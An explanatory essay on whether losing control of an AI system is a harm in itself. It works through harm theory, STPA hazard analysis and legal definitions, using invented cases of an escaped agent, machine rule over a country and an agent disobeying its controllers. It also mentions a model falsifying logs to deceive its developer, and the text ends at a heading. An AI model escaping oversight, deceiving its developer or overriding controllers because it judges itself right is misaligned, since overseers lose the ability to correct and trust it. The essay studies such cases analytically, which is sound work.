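# Is losing control of an AI system a harm in itself, or only through what follows?

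## What is lost, who loses it, and what counts as harm

In work on AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop an AI system. Some official definitions add that there is no clear way to regain control. Researchers use the phrase for quite different events. Some mean the sudden breakout of a system far more capable than people, while others mean a slow handover in which governments and firms leave so many decisions to machines that nobody can take them back. The phrase also covers cases where an operator loses control of one of today's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

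Companies, institutes and regulators plan for loss of control with two kinds of document. A threat model traces step by step how things could go wrong and ends in a list of harms. A severity scale grades events by how bad they are. The writer of either document has to decide whether loss of control is itself a harm, like deaths and financial losses, or only something that can lead to them. A scale that counts only deaths and financial losses gives a grade of zero to a loss of control that causes neither, even if its author never addressed the question.

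*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plots twelve scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for their severity and persistence. According to the summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the lowest of its three degrees of loss of control covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but stay below the economic threshold for a national-level event in the United States, and the highest includes human extinction. An agent that escapes for a week and affects nothing causes neither harm nor inconvenience, so it has no place on the scale unless the escape itself counts as a harm.

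### Two views and four cases

On the consequence view, losing control is bad only because of the damage it leads to or makes more likely. On the in-itself view, losing control harms someone even if no damage follows. Damage here means death, injury, financial loss, broken property or disrupted services.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say the more common view is that loss of control puts a system into a hazardous state, and that only what may result from that state is a harm. They attribute the other view to Francesca Gomez, who called in October 2025 for a severity scale for loss of control. In their summary, she holds that losing control over an AI is in itself a psychological harm, which people should prevent whatever else follows.

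Treating the harm as psychological is a narrower claim than the in-itself view needs. Psychological harm requires someone who feels it, so, oddly, if an agent escaped and only the engineers who caught it ever knew, their distress would be the only harm. A more defensible version locates the harm in what people can no longer do, whether or not they mind or even know.

Four invented cases help to keep the views apart.

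- Case A: an AI agent runs outside its developer's control for nine days and does nothing harmful. The developer then shuts it down.
- Case B: AI systems permanently run a country, and run it well. Its people are richer and healthier than before, but they cannot replace the systems.
- Case C: a fully controlled system makes an error that costs $50 million.
- Case D: an agent runs outside control for nine days, as in case A, and causes a loss of $50 million.

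C and D do the same damage and differ only in control. Anyone who ranks D as worse than C after counting all the effects either holds some form of the in-itself view or takes D as evidence of worse to come. The in-itself view is hard to defend in A, where it is difficult to say who has suffered anything, and the consequence view is hard to defend in B, where the country has done well by every measure of damage.

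### Control of a system and control of one's own affairs

Control over an AI system has at least five aspects: whether the system follows one's wishes or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, whether one can intervene (and how precisely and how often), and whether one can change it or stop it altogether. Each comes in degrees, and a person can have some without the others. An engineer may understand a system that only her manager has the authority to switch off. Control can also be fragile. A developer may control a system in the laboratory but lose control of it outside, just as a poor driver may control a car on a dry road but not in the rain or when tired.

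In case A the developer has lost the power to intervene and to stop the agent, and probably to monitor it. The developer may still understand the agent as well as before. The agent may even have kept doing roughly what the developer wanted, which would explain why nothing bad happened. So an agent can be "outside control" and still do what people want, which is the aspect of control most people care about.

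Case C raises the opposite puzzle, because an error looks like a failure to track someone's wishes. But if every error counted as a loss of control, nobody would ever have controlled anything. Control requires reliability, which allows for exceptions. Engineers who set a target of 95 per cent uptime for a machine accept that it will sometimes be down, and they do not think they have lost control of it whenever it stops. The operators in C knew such an error could happen, and they could see it, correct it and switch the system off.

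The uptime example comes from *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026). They start from people and what they want to do, and think most writing on the subject is wrong to start from the machine and whether people can constrain it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but will still go hungry because he cannot cook.

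The qualifications in the definition exclude three cases. A goal has to be attainable, so being unable to travel faster than light is not a lack of control. Success through luck does not count, so a lottery winner never had control over getting the money. The goal must also not be inevitable. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, so humanity does not control the sunrise, even though people want it.

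Chin and colleagues list four things an individual or group needs to be in control. The individual or group must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, called "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. And the goals of the people and systems they rely on must fit their own well enough. Control in this sense is always relative to someone and to a level. When a truck driver steals the parcels he should deliver, he is in control and the delivery company is not, at least over its deliveries.

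In this sense of control, losing control of an AI system is a different event from losing control of one's own affairs, and either can happen without the other. In case A the developer has lost control of a system, but the developer's wider affairs may go on much as before, and everyone else's certainly do. The reverse happens to the courts that Chin and colleagues mention, which receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can process. They lose control of their own work although no AI system has gained control of anything. On a smaller scale, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) concerns ordinary users of AI assistants. In its account, a person can count as disempowered because a conversation has left him with a false picture of his situation or pressed him towards values that are not his own, even if his underlying abilities are undiminished. The assistant may be entirely under its operator's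 control.

Writers on the subject often assume that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of what people care about. Chin and colleagues observe that it is not always clear how, concretely, this would happen. This matters to anyone writing a scale for grading incidents, because most of the arguments that make loss of control sound like a harm in itself are about people losing control of their own affairs, while most of the incidents to be graded involve losing control of a system.

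Case B combines the two. Its people get much of what they want, but on the definition above it is doubtful that they have even the half of control that consists of achieving goals, because they would prosper whatever they decided. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this kind of outcome as an endpoint separate from extinction and collapse, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It requires both the loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it, so dependence on machines or a temporary interruption is not enough. Case B meets both conditions, and case A meets neither.

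### What counts as harm

Philosophers have no agreed account of harm, and the leading accounts differ on case B in particular. The most prominent one compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. In Hanna's (2015) formulation, from *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world without the event than she is as a result of it. In Carlson's (2018) version, an event is beneficial overall if and only if the person is worse off in that world. The account suits anyone who has to put numbers on incidents, since the difference in the person's well-being between the two worlds is a natural measure of the size of the harm.

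Cases C and D are easy to judge on this account. Somebody has been harmed, because they are $50 million poorer than they would have been. Case A is nearly as easy. If we set aside fright and the cost of the search, nobody is worse off than if the agent had stayed where it belonged, so nobody has been harmed.

Whether Case B counts as harm depends on what one compares it with. If the old government would otherwise have carried on, corrupt and broke, the people are better off with the machines. If the same systems would otherwise have advised elected ministers who could overrule them or switch them off, the country might have had most of the wealth and kept its say in how it was governed. Alastair Norcross holds that only such comparisons make sense. On his view, an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, and there is no further fact about whether it harms.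 Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. The dispute matters for a severity scale because an author who grades B has to state the alternative. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, finds it more plausible to compare how a person fares now with how they fared earlier than with how they would have fared otherwise, though she does not think the earlier comparison fully accounts for harm. It would at least fix the baseline in B, where people used to be poorer and sicker but could vote their rulers out.

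Even with the baseline fixed, "worse off" can mean worse off on the whole or worse off in some respect. In an example from Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), a drug cures your paralysed left hand but paralyses your right little finger. You are much better off on the whole, but the drug has still harmed you. Philosophers call this a pro tanto harm, meaning a harmful feature of an event that may be good overall. Case B could be similar, with the loss of the power to replace the government being a harm even if gains in wealth and health outweigh it.

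As Rabenberg points out, anyone who says that the drug harms you and also leaves you better off must think that well-being has more than one component. In case B the missing component would be a say in one's own government. If a say is part of a good life in the way that health is, the people of B have suffered a harm, which may be small or enormous. If it is only a means to health, wealth and safety, they have lost a means they no longer need. No account of harm settles which view is right, and this is by design. Rabenberg accepts the philosopher Ben Bradley's requirement that an account of harm should not presuppose any particular theory of well-being.

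The counterfactual account has well-known problems. Suppose Jim breaks someone's arm, but if he had not, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The victim is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that Jim has done no harm. Rabenberg thinks this is absurd enough to reject the account. Likewise, if a rival's agent would have broken loose on the same day and caused the same $50 million loss, case D would not be a harm on this account. Omissions are also a problem. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives the example of Batman not giving Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, but Batman has not harmed him.

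The main rival to the comparative account holds that to suffer harm is simply to be in a bad state. Seana Shiffrin, its best-known defender, says a condition harms a person when it is so foreign to her that it is severely cut off from what she wills or substantially conflicts with it. Elizabeth Harman defends a broader version. One can fill it in, as Rabenberg does, by listing the components of well-being, such as autonomy, and setting an acceptable minimum for each.

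On this account, the people of case B are harmed as soon as their autonomy falls below the minimum, and no comparison with a baseline is needed. Shiffrin's own version is less definite, because it depends on their will. Their situation clearly conflicts with their will if they want to choose their government and cannot, but it may not if they are content, unless we count what they would object to on reflection. A will-based account can even apply to case A, where the engineers badly want to stop the agent and cannot. But a conflict with someone's will does not seem to be enough for harm. Rabenberg's counterexample is a child whose parent orders her to stop playing in the mud. Her will is thoroughly thwarted, but it would be strained to say that she has been harmed.

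The rival account also makes it hard to count lost money as a harm. Shiffrin holds that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm; Rabenberg finds this strange, since one can become worse off without being badly off. By Shiffrin's reasoning, if the owner in C and D were rich enough to be little affected by losing $50 million, the plainest damage in the four cases would not be a harm. Lost money is hardest to count as a harm on the same account that most easily counts lost autonomy as one, so that account is a poor basis for a scale that has to grade both.

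*A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that neither the counterfactual account nor its causal competitor is probably true. On the causal account, to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state. Nobody can delay a severity scale until that dispute is settled. But the accounts rarely differ over ordinary damage, apart from odd cases like the billionaire. People disagree about B because they disagree about the value of having a say in one's own affairs.

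### Wrongs, risks and bad states

Harming someone is different from wronging them. Rabenberg says the billionaire suffers the same harm whether his thousand dollars go missing by accident or are stolen, but only the theft wrongs him. A person can also be wronged without being harmed, when someone violates her rights but leaves her no worse off. That is one way to describe what might be wrong in case A, where the developer exposed strangers to a danger they had not agreed to and nothing came of it.

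A risk of harm is also different from a harm. Suppose that on the first day of case A the chance of a $50 million loss was one in a thousand. The expected damage, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, was $50,000. After the shutdown, the actual damage was zero. A scale used during an incident and a scale used in the report afterwards can therefore grade the same nine days differently, and both grades can be correct. The view that losing control in case A was a harm in itself largely depends on whether a risk that never turns into damage still harms the people who bore it.

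Harm also differs from a bad state of affairs because it happens to someone. Rabenberg notes that when people say Bob was harmed on his way to the store, they mean that something happened to him there, not merely that things were going badly for him. The grandchildren of the people in case B were born under the machines and have never lost anything. Their situation may be bad, but it is less clear that it is a harm to them. Matthew Hanser takes harm in the basic sense to be the loss of some quantity of a basic good, such as sight or intelligence. He adds derivative harms, the simplest of which is being kept from gaining such a good. On this account, the grandparents would be harmed by the loss and the grandchildren by being kept from gaining what was lost. Any estimate of how bad a permanent loss of control is has to include both groups, and the second keeps growing.

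### Valuable in itself, valuable as a means

Something is valuable in itself if it would still be worth having without anything it leads to. Money is valuable as a means, since it would be worth nothing to its owner if it couldn't buy anything. People disagree about other cases. Rabenberg reads Bradley as holding that bodily health is good only because it gives us pleasant experiences. Rabenberg himself thinks that, other things equal, a healthy unconscious person is better off than an unhealthy unconscious one. Case B tests control in the same way, by removing the control but keeping the good results, so that we can ask whether anything is missing.

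Whether losing control is a harm in itself depends on what the control is over. Many philosophers regard control over oneself as good in itself, and control over another person as bad in itself. Control over a mere tool seems valuable only because it is useful. In case A, the developer lost control over a tool for nine days, so it is hard to call that loss a harm on the ground that control is valuable in itself.

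Harms can similarly be extrinsic or intrinsic. An event is an extrinsic harm if it is harmful because of its effects, and an intrinsic harm if it is itself the harm. On the in-itself view, loss of control is an intrinsic and pro tanto harm, meaning that it is harmful in one respect even if it is not harmful overall. A defender of this view can therefore accept that case B is beneficial overall and still hold that it contains a harm, so the objection that B is not harmful overall does not contradict her.

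The in-itself view also does not require that control be valuable in itself. Hanser describes basic goods as, roughly, those that make possible many of the things that go into a reasonably happy life. Sight is one. A person who goes blind is harmed immediately, before her blindness has kept her from doing anything, even if she valued sight only for what it let her do. Control over one's own affairs fits that description about as well as sight does, so on this reasoning the people of case B were harmed on the day they lost it.

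## Loss or hazard: what definitions and laws already assume

Safety engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid separately from the dangerous conditions that can cause them. Anyone writing a threat model must put loss of control on one of these lists, whatever philosophers conclude about harm. The most explicit rules for telling the two apart come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method with examples from aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power.

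### Losses and hazards in STPA

An STPA analyst starts by identifying everyone with a stake in the system and what each of them values. She then restates each value as a loss, such as "loss of life" for passengers or "loss of power generation" for a power company. Any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable can count as a loss, not only injury or broken equipment. Leveson and Thomas give a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information and dissatisfied customers as examples.

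The analyst then lists the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around the system are bad enough. It has to be a state of the whole system, so a leaking hydraulic line can cause a hazard but isn't one itself. It also has to be a state that the designers want to prevent. An aircraft being too close to another aircraft is therefore a hazard, but an aircraft being in flight is not, even though it could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.

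A hazard does not always lead to a loss. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas and the wind carries it out to sea, nobody is hurt, but the release was still a hazard. Case A, where the escaped agent happened to do no damage, looks much like this.

Engineers list hazards separately from losses because hazards lie within the system they are building, while losses often depend on things outside it. They can design a plant so that it doesn't release gas, but they can't control the wind or move the nearest town.

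The analyst lists each hazard with the losses it can lead to, and leaves out any condition that can't lead to one of them. She then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as that aircraft must keep a minimum distance from one another. She can add a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and keep them from colliding. In the later steps, she models who controls what, looks for control actions that could produce a hazard, and works out why anyone would take them.

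Policy writers don't all use "hazard" in this sense. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* defines a hazard as a probability of future harm and a harm as a negative impact that has already happened. Under that definition an escaped agent raises a hazard, whereas in STPA the escape is itself a hazard. The difference causes problems only if someone reads a number from one framework as if it came from the other.

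These rules don't settle whether loss of control is a loss or a hazard, since any stakeholder can nominate it as a loss. But they make it awkward to list as one. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to mention individual components or specific causes in the list of losses, and "loss of control of the agent" mentions a component. The analyst has to say instead what somebody values and no longer has. That is easy in case B, where citizens have lost the power to replace their government. In case A the best candidate is something like "people lose the power to stop a system that they set running", but people may not value that power apart from the trouble it prevents.

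### Where analysts put loss of control

Aviation engineers treat loss of control as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give an uncontrolled aircraft as an example of an unsafe condition, and Thomas's *STPA intro* (2020) lists loss of controlled flight among the system hazards in its analysis of an airliner that hit a sea wall. This is uncontroversial, presumably because people don't value controlling an aeroplane for its own sake.

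Most writers on AI follow the same practice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks and models each as a series of steps from an initial hazard to the resulting harms. Barrett and colleagues explain that loss of control is a hazardous state because someone's well-being depends on the correct operation of a system that humanity no longer controls. This explanation fits case B, where people depend on the machines for everything, better than case A, where nobody depends on the agent and the danger comes from what it might do to strangers.

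The accident model behind STPA, called System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), complicates matters because in it loss of control is also the general cause of accidents. Engineers who use STAMP think of safety as keeping a system within certain limits, and if the system leaves those limits, they conclude that control over it was inadequate. The controller may be a pilot, a company or a regulator, and the system they control is usually an arrangement of people, rules and machines.

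In this sense case C involves a loss of control too, because the company failed to keep its operations within safe limits, even though its operators never lost control of the AI system. Anyone who borrows STAMP's vocabulary for an AI severity scale has to say whether "control" means control over the AI system or over the whole operation. If it means the whole operation, C and D both involve a loss of control, so loss of control no longer distinguishes them.

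Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to a fictional intelligence agency that gives an AI agent access to terrorism suspects' chat messages. The agent is supposed to flag any conversation in which someone is planning a bombing, and human controllers check samples of what it flags and what it ignores. The analysis has one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, a bomb threat that nobody has identified. Barrett and colleagues treat losing control of the agent as one of the reasons a threat might go unidentified, rather than as a loss or hazard.

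Two of their scenarios show what this placement implies. In one, the agent finds patterns in the data that predict bomb plots better than its controllers' search terms, so it stops relying on the terms. The controllers notice and correct it, which makes a missed bomb more likely. In the other, the agent refuses to flag a particular term because doing so would bury the human staff in false alarms, and the controllers can again make things worse by insisting. If the only loss is a bomb, the agent's disobedience is an improvement in both scenarios.

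If the analyst listed loss of control as a second loss, the same disobedience would count as a harm to be weighed against the lower risk of a bombing. Many people would want it to count, because an agent that ignores orders when it is right may also ignore them when it is wrong, and its controllers may not be able to tell which is happening. But this is a worry about future bombings, so it is a reason to list the disobedience as a hazard. To list it as a loss, the analyst would need to identify someone who minds being disobeyed even if the agent is always right.

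Case B is different because the usual reading leaves room for the in-itself view. Barrett and colleagues' examples of large-scale losses include economic collapse and authoritarian control. People under authoritarian control lose their say in how they live, though some may be no poorer. An analyst who accepts authoritarian control as a loss would need a reason to exclude case B, where people have lost the same say to machines. The analyst might argue that the machines govern well, but that reason would also exclude well-run dictatorships.

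### Case A, written twice

Suppose the developer in case A had analysed the agent before the escape. If the analyst treats loss of control as a hazard, a short version might look like this:

- Loss 1: people outside the company lose money or property.
- Loss 2: sensitive information leaks.
- Hazard: the agent runs where the developer cannot direct or stop it (leads to losses 1 and 2).
- Constraint 1: the agent must run only where the developer can direct and stop it.
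- Constraint 2: if the agent runs anywhere else, the developer must detect it and keep it from causing loss 1 or 2.

If she treats loss of control as a loss, the list of losses grows and the hazard has to change:

- Losses 1 and 2: as before.
- Loss 3: people lose the power to stop a system that they set running.
- Hazard: the agent can reach computers that the developer cannot shut down (leads to losses 1, 2 and 3).
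- Constraint 1: the agent must be able to reach only computers that the developer can shut down.
- Constraint 2: if the agent can reach others, the developer must close the route before the agent uses it.

If the escape itself is an outcome to avoid, the hazard must come before it. An agent that could escape but never does is therefore in a hazardous state on the second analysis but not on the first. This may make little practical difference to prevention, because a careful analyst who lists loss of control as a hazard will ask in STPA's last step how the agent could escape, and will find the open route.

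The two analyses differ more once the agent has escaped. On the hazard analysis, the developer broke constraint 1 on the first day but met the second half of constraint 2 for all nine days, since no damage occurred. On the loss analysis, loss 3 happened on the first day and the developer could only limit how long it lasted, so a two-day escape would have been better than a nine-day one even if neither did damage.

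When stopping the agent costs something, as it usually does, the analyst's choice can change the decision. With the odds assumed earlier, the expected damage on the first day of case A was $50,000. Suppose the only sure way to stop the agent that day is to shut down a data centre, at a cost of $200,000. A manager who counts only damage will look for a cheaper way and leave the agent running in the meantime. A manager who also counts loss 3 will shut the data centre down if ending the loss of control is worth more than $150,000 to her. Somebody has to supply that value, because STPA contains no prices.

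The hazard analysis does not make people careless. STPA defines a hazard by its worst case, without any probability, so an engineer who follows it strictly has to try to stop the agent in either version. The manager may have left the worst outcomes out of her cost estimates. An additional one in ten thousand chance of a $5 billion loss would add $500,000 to the expected damage, making it cheaper to shut down the data centre.

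The analyses can also differ on when the emergency ends. Suppose that on the fourth day the developer cuts the agent's computers off from every network. The agent keeps running on machines that nobody can log into yet, but it can no longer affect anything. If the isolation is secure, the danger of losses 1 and 2 is over, and the team can go home. Loss 3 continues until someone can switch the agent off. Most people would probably agree that the team can go home, which counts against treating loss 3 as a separate loss in this case.

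Whoever writes the incident report will describe a near miss if loss of control counts as a hazard, and an accident if it counts as a loss. Companies tend to have strict rules for reporting accidents and looser ones for near misses. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson's work, describe how control systems decay when nothing has gone wrong for a while and people become complacent. In one of their scenarios, a regulator or company relaxes its rules after a quiet period, taking its good luck as proof that the rules were unnecessary. A developer who records case A as "no losses" risks making the same mistake.

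A rule can ensure that losses of control get reported by listing them as losses or by requiring people to report hazards. The second approach doesn't commit anyone to the view that losing control is a harm in itself. The choice still affects the statistics, because a company whose agents escape forty times in a year without doing damage will record forty losses under the first approach and none under the second.

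### Which harms belong in safety engineering

Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders put almost anything on the list of losses, but many safety engineers define harm much more narrowly. For decades they have tried to reduce the risk of physical harm to people and property, and more recently to the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains why this worked well: physical harm is easy to observe and measure, almost everyone agrees that it is bad, and older machines could hardly cause any other kind. AI systems can cause other kinds, so the question is how far to extend the list.

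Fearnley and colleagues want to add psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This includes even passing frustration, but they consider a system unsafe only if the risk it poses is unacceptable. They cite a precedent from social media regulation, the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as physical or psychological.

They want to leave out systemic harms, such as discrimination and the erosion of democratic norms, which affect whole communities and social structures. One of their reasons is that such harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as much as on any machine, so engineers have no good way to estimate them. They also worry that "safety" will lose any specific meaning. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that the word had been stretched to cover "pretty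 much all values under the sun", and the journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs.

Others define AI safety more broadly. The British government's AI Safety Institute has included a system's influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. Alondra Nelson and Seth Lazar wrote in *Science* that making advanced AI safe also means understanding and reducing the risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

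The proposal by Fearnley and colleagues has an odd result in the invented cases. In case A, the distress of the engineers who spent nine days looking for the agent would be a harm that a safety assessment should consider. In case B, a whole people has lost the power to govern itself, but Fearnley and colleagues assign political harms like this to "ethical AI", which they distinguish from "safe AI". Their scheme therefore covers Gomez's version of the in-itself view, on which losing control is a psychological harm, but mostly excludes the more plausible version, on which the harm lies in what people can no longer do.

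Their practical objection is also weaker for case B than for most systemic harms. It is hard to measure how much a chatbot has eroded democratic norms, but fairly easy to find out whether a people can still replace its rulers. The hard part is predicting, years ahead, which AI systems will leave a people unable to do so. Their worry about the meaning of "safety" is harder to answer. One reply is that someone should guard against case B, but not necessarily safety engineers.

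The debate affects how analysts draw bow-tie diagrams, which put an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In an example from Fearnley and colleagues, the event is a chatbot producing abusive text, and the consequences are minor and major psychological harms. An analyst could put loss of control in the middle without deciding whether it is a harm. But in case B, the right-hand side would be nearly empty unless the analyst counted losing one's say as a harm.

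### How official texts define loss of control

Most official definitions of loss of control don't require any damage. This gives only limited support to the view that losing control is a harm in itself, because defining an event doesn't settle whether it is bad. A gas leak, for example, can be defined without mentioning explosions, even if leaks are bad only because of explosions, poisoning and waste. But the definitions do determine which events a company has to look for, and some also show how the people who wrote them saw the relation between the event and the harm.

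The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, includes loss of control among the systemic risks that companies should assess and reduce. Barrett and colleagues quote its definition as "risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". The word "from" suggests the hazard reading, since it makes the loss of ability the source of the risks. The definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent or to cause damage. Cases A, B and D fit it, but case C doesn't.

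The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If criminals captured the agent in case A and directed it themselves, the developer would have lost control, but the definition wouldn't apply because the criminals would control the agent.

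Whether case A fits the report's definition may depend on when an official applies it, while case B fits at any time. On the third day of case A, the engineers may have had no idea how to reach the agent, but on the ninth they switched it off. An official could reasonably call it a loss of control during the incident, and another could reasonably deny that a month later.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions and notes this difference over regaining control. It also finds that "loss of control" has no single meaning in older industries. In car safety engineering, it can mean that a vehicle leaves the path its driver intended. In nuclear power, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or that someone has mislaid a licensed radioactive source. The mislaid source is the nearest parallel to case A, because an owner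 has lost track of something dangerous and perhaps nobody has come near it.

RAND, an American research organisation, includes consequences in its definition of loss of control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, "leading to unintended and ...". This wording seems to require actual consequences, though they need only be potentially catastrophic. On a strict reading, case A isn't a loss of control unless the cost of the search counts as a consequence.

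That is awkward for a report on emergency planning, because planners want to act before the consequences arrive. Somani and colleagues clearly want this too. They complain that there are no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response, and they recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting such events. A looser reading, which requires only that the failure of oversight be of a kind that leads to such consequences, would serve them better.

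In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely "adverse AI incidents" are, including loss-of-control scenarios. Its definition of these scenarios, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, is a list joined by "or". An AI system might act against its instructions, break rules set by people, change its own safety constraints without permission, go beyond its intended scope, pursue goals its operators didn't intend, or undermine attempts to oversee it or shut it down. The last item is a system that otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

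On the natural reading, the phrase about harm to humanity applies only to the last item, so an AI system that breaks a single rule is a loss-of-control scenario even if nobody suffers. A court might instead take "otherwise" to mean that every item must be harmful to humanity, which would make the definition very narrow. The natural reading would also, strangely, count the fully controlled system in case C as out of control, since its error may well have gone against its instructions. A scale based on this wording could not distinguish C from D.

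Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against describing hazards with vague words such as "unsafe" and "unintended", because these words don't specify the condition to prevent. RAND's definition uses "unintended", and the bill's "unpredictable" is vague in much the same way. The European definition is more specific, because an engineer can test whether a system can be directed, modified and shut down.

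### What the laws count

Most incident-reporting statutes tie the duty to report to damage. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the clearest example. The law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

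The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. One is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". Another is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury. A California State Assembly committee's analysis gives both conditions in the same words. The law does not define loss of control, but the requirement of death or injury makes this less important, since a developer will usually notice an injury first and ask about control afterwards.

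The third kind is harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" comes true. The law defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain types. One of these types is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Lost control thus appears in the law a second time, again as a possible cause of harm.

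On the facts given, the developer in Case D would not have to report the incident under these provisions. The agent was out of control and cost someone $50 million, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the same agent had caused one person to break a wrist, the developer would have had to report it.

The fourth kind is the exception because it doesn't require any damage. A developer has to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The clause applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the agent in case A falsified its logs to hide where it was, the developer might have to report it on the first day. The clause wouldn't apply if the agent got out through a route that someone had forgotten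 to close and hid nothing.

This clause makes losing control through deception reportable even when it is harmless, so ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* is not quite right that the law requires reports only in cases of physical harm. The clause could be read as a step towards the in-itself view, but its second limit counts against that reading. The deception matters because it shows that a catastrophe has become more likely, which makes it a hazard in the sense of STPA.

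SB 53 deals with other hazards through planning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover models that get around oversight when the company uses them internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. An escape like the one in case A might appear in those summaries, but it wouldn't appear in the anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027. Anyone who uses that report to estimate how often developers lose control of their models will therefore get too low a figure.

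The law's rule for urgent cases has a similar gap. A developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but the rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model is out of control and about to hurt someone for the first time, that counts only if the model has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth clause describes.

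ITPro reported that New York's planned RAISE Act would require companies to report a potential risk of serious harm even before an incident happened. New York has since amended the act, so the current law may differ.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to someone's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Such a breach doesn't require injury or financial loss. If the agent in case A had copied patients' medical records while it was loose, the breach of their data protection rights could make it a serious incident, even if nobody ever read the copies.

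So European law already treats some setbacks as reportable even when they cause no damage. But these setbacks are breaches of people's rights, and losing control of a system doesn't by itself breach anyone's rights. The provision fits the view that losing control is a harm in itself where the loss deprives people of something they have a right to, as it may in case B. It doesn't cover case A.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explicitly distinguished losses from hazards in 2024. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights. Case A is a hazard under these definitions. Case B can reasonably be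 called an incident, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to take part in the government of one's country.

| Text | Trigger | Must damage occur? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | No |
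| RAND (Somani and colleagues) | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended consequences | Some consequence must follow, but it need not be a catastrophe |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | An AI system breaks its instructions, exceeds its scope or undermines oversight, among other things | No, on the natural reading, except in the final catch-all |
| SB 53, loss-of-control clause | A developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
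| SB 53, deception clause | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An AI system's malfunction leads to a listed result | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
| OECD, "AI incident" | An AI system leads to a listed harm | Yes, or a violation of human rights |
| OECD, "AI hazard" | An AI system could plausibly lead to a listed harm | No |

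## The argument from raised risk

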